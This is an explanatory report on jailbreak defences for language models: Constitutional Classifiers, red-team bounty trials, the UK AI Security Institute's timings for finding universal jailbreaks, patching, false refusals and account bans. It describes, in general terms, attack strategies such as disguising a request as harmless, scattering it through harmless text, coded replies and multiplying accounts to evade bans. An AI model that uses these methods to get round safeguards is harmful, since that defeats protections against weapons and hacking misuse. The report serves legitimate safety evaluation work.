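Limits matter even more for long tasks. OpenAI argues that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the effort required rises exponentially if each turn needs its own jailbreak. This is true only if a failure ends the attack. Suppose a task takes 50 turns and each jailbreak works one time in ten. An attacker who can retry each turn needs about 500 attempts on average, but one who must start again after any failure has practically no chance. A universal jailbreak avoids this problem by working on nearly every turn, which is why most trials of safeguards test for one.

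### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. The system's constitution lists permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but not obtaining restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training wrote requests and replies for each subject on the list. The researchers varied these by translating and paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks, and they had a model invent further attacks. They also included harmless text so that the classifiers would learn what to let through. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples, which makes retraining fairly quick.

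The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it, and after each token $k$ it estimates

$$p(y=1\mid t_{1:k}),$$

the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, given the first $k$ tokens. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. Training gradually replaces each estimate with the highest one so far, because a single high score is enough to end a reply in use.

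### The first trials

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this, and probably about 4,700, though the estimate relies partly on self-reported hours.

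None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level of detail, and no report answered more than five in full detail. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

In the most successful reports, participants mainly used two strategies: rephrasing a question so that it sounded harmless, which took little effort, and drawing out very long replies that earned points in the automated scoring. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these replies were much less useful than their scores suggest.

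The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic had set it to catch as much as possible, so the trial shows what classifiers can block when false refusals hardly matter.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts with different layers of protection.

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
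| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that worked on an unprotected model, and the two classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. The success rate without protection was low, probably because many participants had changed a question's meaning to get it past the classifiers, so even a full answer didn't count as a success.

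A later, more practical version used smaller classifiers, covered only chemical weapons, and blocked more than 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training. Without the classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14%. The classifiers raised the share of real conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. These are the figures to use for added refusals and computation, but they come from a different system than the one people had attacked for thousands of hours. A failure rate of nearly 5% per attempt would be high if an attacker could retry freely, although no single disguise worked on all ten test questions.

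### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing broke the older design. In about 695,000 queries, participants found 13 high-risk jailbreaks, defined as attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The four that got answers to all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find.

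Some attacks split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text. Others made the model reply in coded terms that a classifier could not interpret from the reply alone. Both kinds tended to make the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one such attack cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two results because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

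Anthropic's answer was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This made coded replies easier to recognise but cost 50% more than the old pair of classifiers. To save money, the researchers first put a cheaper classifier in front of it, and then replaced that with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's own activations. At each token, the probe calculates

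$$p_t=\sigma(w^\top a_t+b),$$

where $a_t$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities:

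$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Combining the probe with a classifier works better than using two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. The probe may also help with languages or encodings that the larger model can process but a small classifier can miss.

| System | Queries by participants | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
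|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in efficiency, as the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. When Anthropic ran it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, it refused 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% from the first paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new methods.

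The gain in security is less certain. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found their one high-risk jailbreak after 30 hours. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce about 3.7 such jailbreaks, but they would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between trials, and the systems guarded different models.

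A reward programme can miss a universal jailbreak. Participants found none that worked against the two classifiers run in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. On the other hand, participants could keep trying after the classifiers blocked them, while a provider could ban a customer who did the same.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the earlier system, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours on the later one, using a new attack. The institute attributes such progress to added layers of protection,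 including better safety training, Constitutional Classifiers and faster repairs.

The improvement was much smaller for other subjects. In a December 2025 talk about the institute's work, Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biology and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, compared with five hours for those from others.

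Getting some models to help with hacking has since become harder. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request in its test of GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of the system card.

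These times are rough, and they measure how long it takes to find an attack rather than to use it. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in seconds until the provider blocks it. The times may also understate how long an outsider would need. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, access to the reasoning of its monitoring models and the option to switch off some protections.

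Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol using fixed disguises. The institute's experts succeeded with GPT-5.6, but they could adapt their attacks, so the two results are compatible. Together, they suggest that the strongest services now stop ready-made attacks, but that skilled people with a day to work can still get past the safeguards.

### Repairs after a successful attack

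Providers can retrain a model or classifier once they learn of an attack. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks the institute had reported on GPT-5.6 before release, but the institute expected more testing to uncover similar ones. After the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, and the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer work.

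Fixes for jailbreaks work best against exact copies of published prompts. Timm and colleagues adapted most published jailbreaks before using them because they expected providers to have blocked the widely shared wording. The underlying ideas often still worked in a new form.

Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking, to help decide which need attention first. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easy it is to discover. A simple rewording would score high on the last two. But a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, however easy it is to use.

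### Narrow coverage and false alarms

The strongest safeguards protect against only a few kinds of severe harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the model's additional safeguards block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The hacking classifiers on Fable 5 cover fraud and scams only when they involve malware or other hacking, although separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects. These limits help explain why Franco's attacks on Fable 5.1 worked far more often for psychological manipulation than for hacking.

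Anthropic defends this focus. When a researcher publicised a way to keep Fable 5 talking despite its refusals, the company told SecurityWeek that this was a well-known limitation of nearly all language models and that it did not disable the separate classifiers. That answer is reasonable for biological weapons, but it does little to address concerns about harassment or self-harm, where refusal training may be the main protection.

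Wider coverage would probably cause more false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute notes that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to safeguard without blocking legitimate work. Hacking is difficult to safeguard because defenders and criminals often need the same help. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from helping with penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems, until Anthropic has better ways to limit such help to people it trusts.

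Anthropic also blocks many requests that it considers probably harmless. It says its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that users can trick them, so it set the classifiers to allow only requests that look clearly safe. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology, Anthropic accepted a high rate of false alarms at launch, then loosened the blocks in August 2026.

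The refusal rate of 0.05% is weak evidence of how often a biologist using Fable 5 will be refused, because it comes from an earlier system that guarded a different model and averages over all users, most of whom never ask about biology. Even in the 2025 trial, false alarms rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

Safeguards outside the model can let a developer relax the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol declined 1.1% of harmless biology requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5. It gave unsafe replies to 5.7% of the most dangerous biology prompts, up from 4.2%. These figures exclude the effect of the separate monitors, which are meant to catch what the model fails to refuse. If the monitors work, users get more help at little extra risk, but the service depends more heavily on them.

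Telling users when a safeguard has blocked them is fairer, but it also helps attackers test its limits. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards. It explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic later said that hiding the safeguards was the wrong trade-off, apologised and made them visible.

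### Privacy, extra accounts and open models

Screening software examines every conversation, including those about health or confidential work. In Anthropic's 2026 design, the probe clears about 94.5% of traffic without passing it to a second model. Bans are more intrusive because the provider has to link suspicious requests to a person or account over time. Companies also differ in the data they use for training. Sharma and colleagues collected harmless examples from contractors instead of customers, while OpenAI's biology safety training for GPT-5.6 includes examples from real use.

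Attackers can get around bans by opening more accounts. In the example above, 20 accounts with 50 attempts each would restore the attacker's chance of success to 63%. Bans therefore work better if new accounts are expensive or hard to get, or if the provider can recognise the same person behind several of them. A provider can also reserve its most dangerous capabilities for customers it has checked, so that opening a new anonymous account doesn't give access to them. OpenAI lists this kind of trusted access among its safeguards for GPT-5.6. A banned customer can still switch to a competitor, and this is a practical option because Timm and colleagues found large differences between companies.

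Open-weight models are the hardest to safeguard because anyone who downloads one can switch off the classifiers around it and cheaply remove its refusal training, and the developer can't repair copies that people already have. The UK AI Security Institute mentions early evidence that leaving dangerous material out of the training data can keep a model from learning harmful skills, but it is unclear how well this works in practice.

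The institute replies to this objection that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still give governments and companies time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available. Its 2025 report cited estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, which gives a rough idea of how much time they might have.
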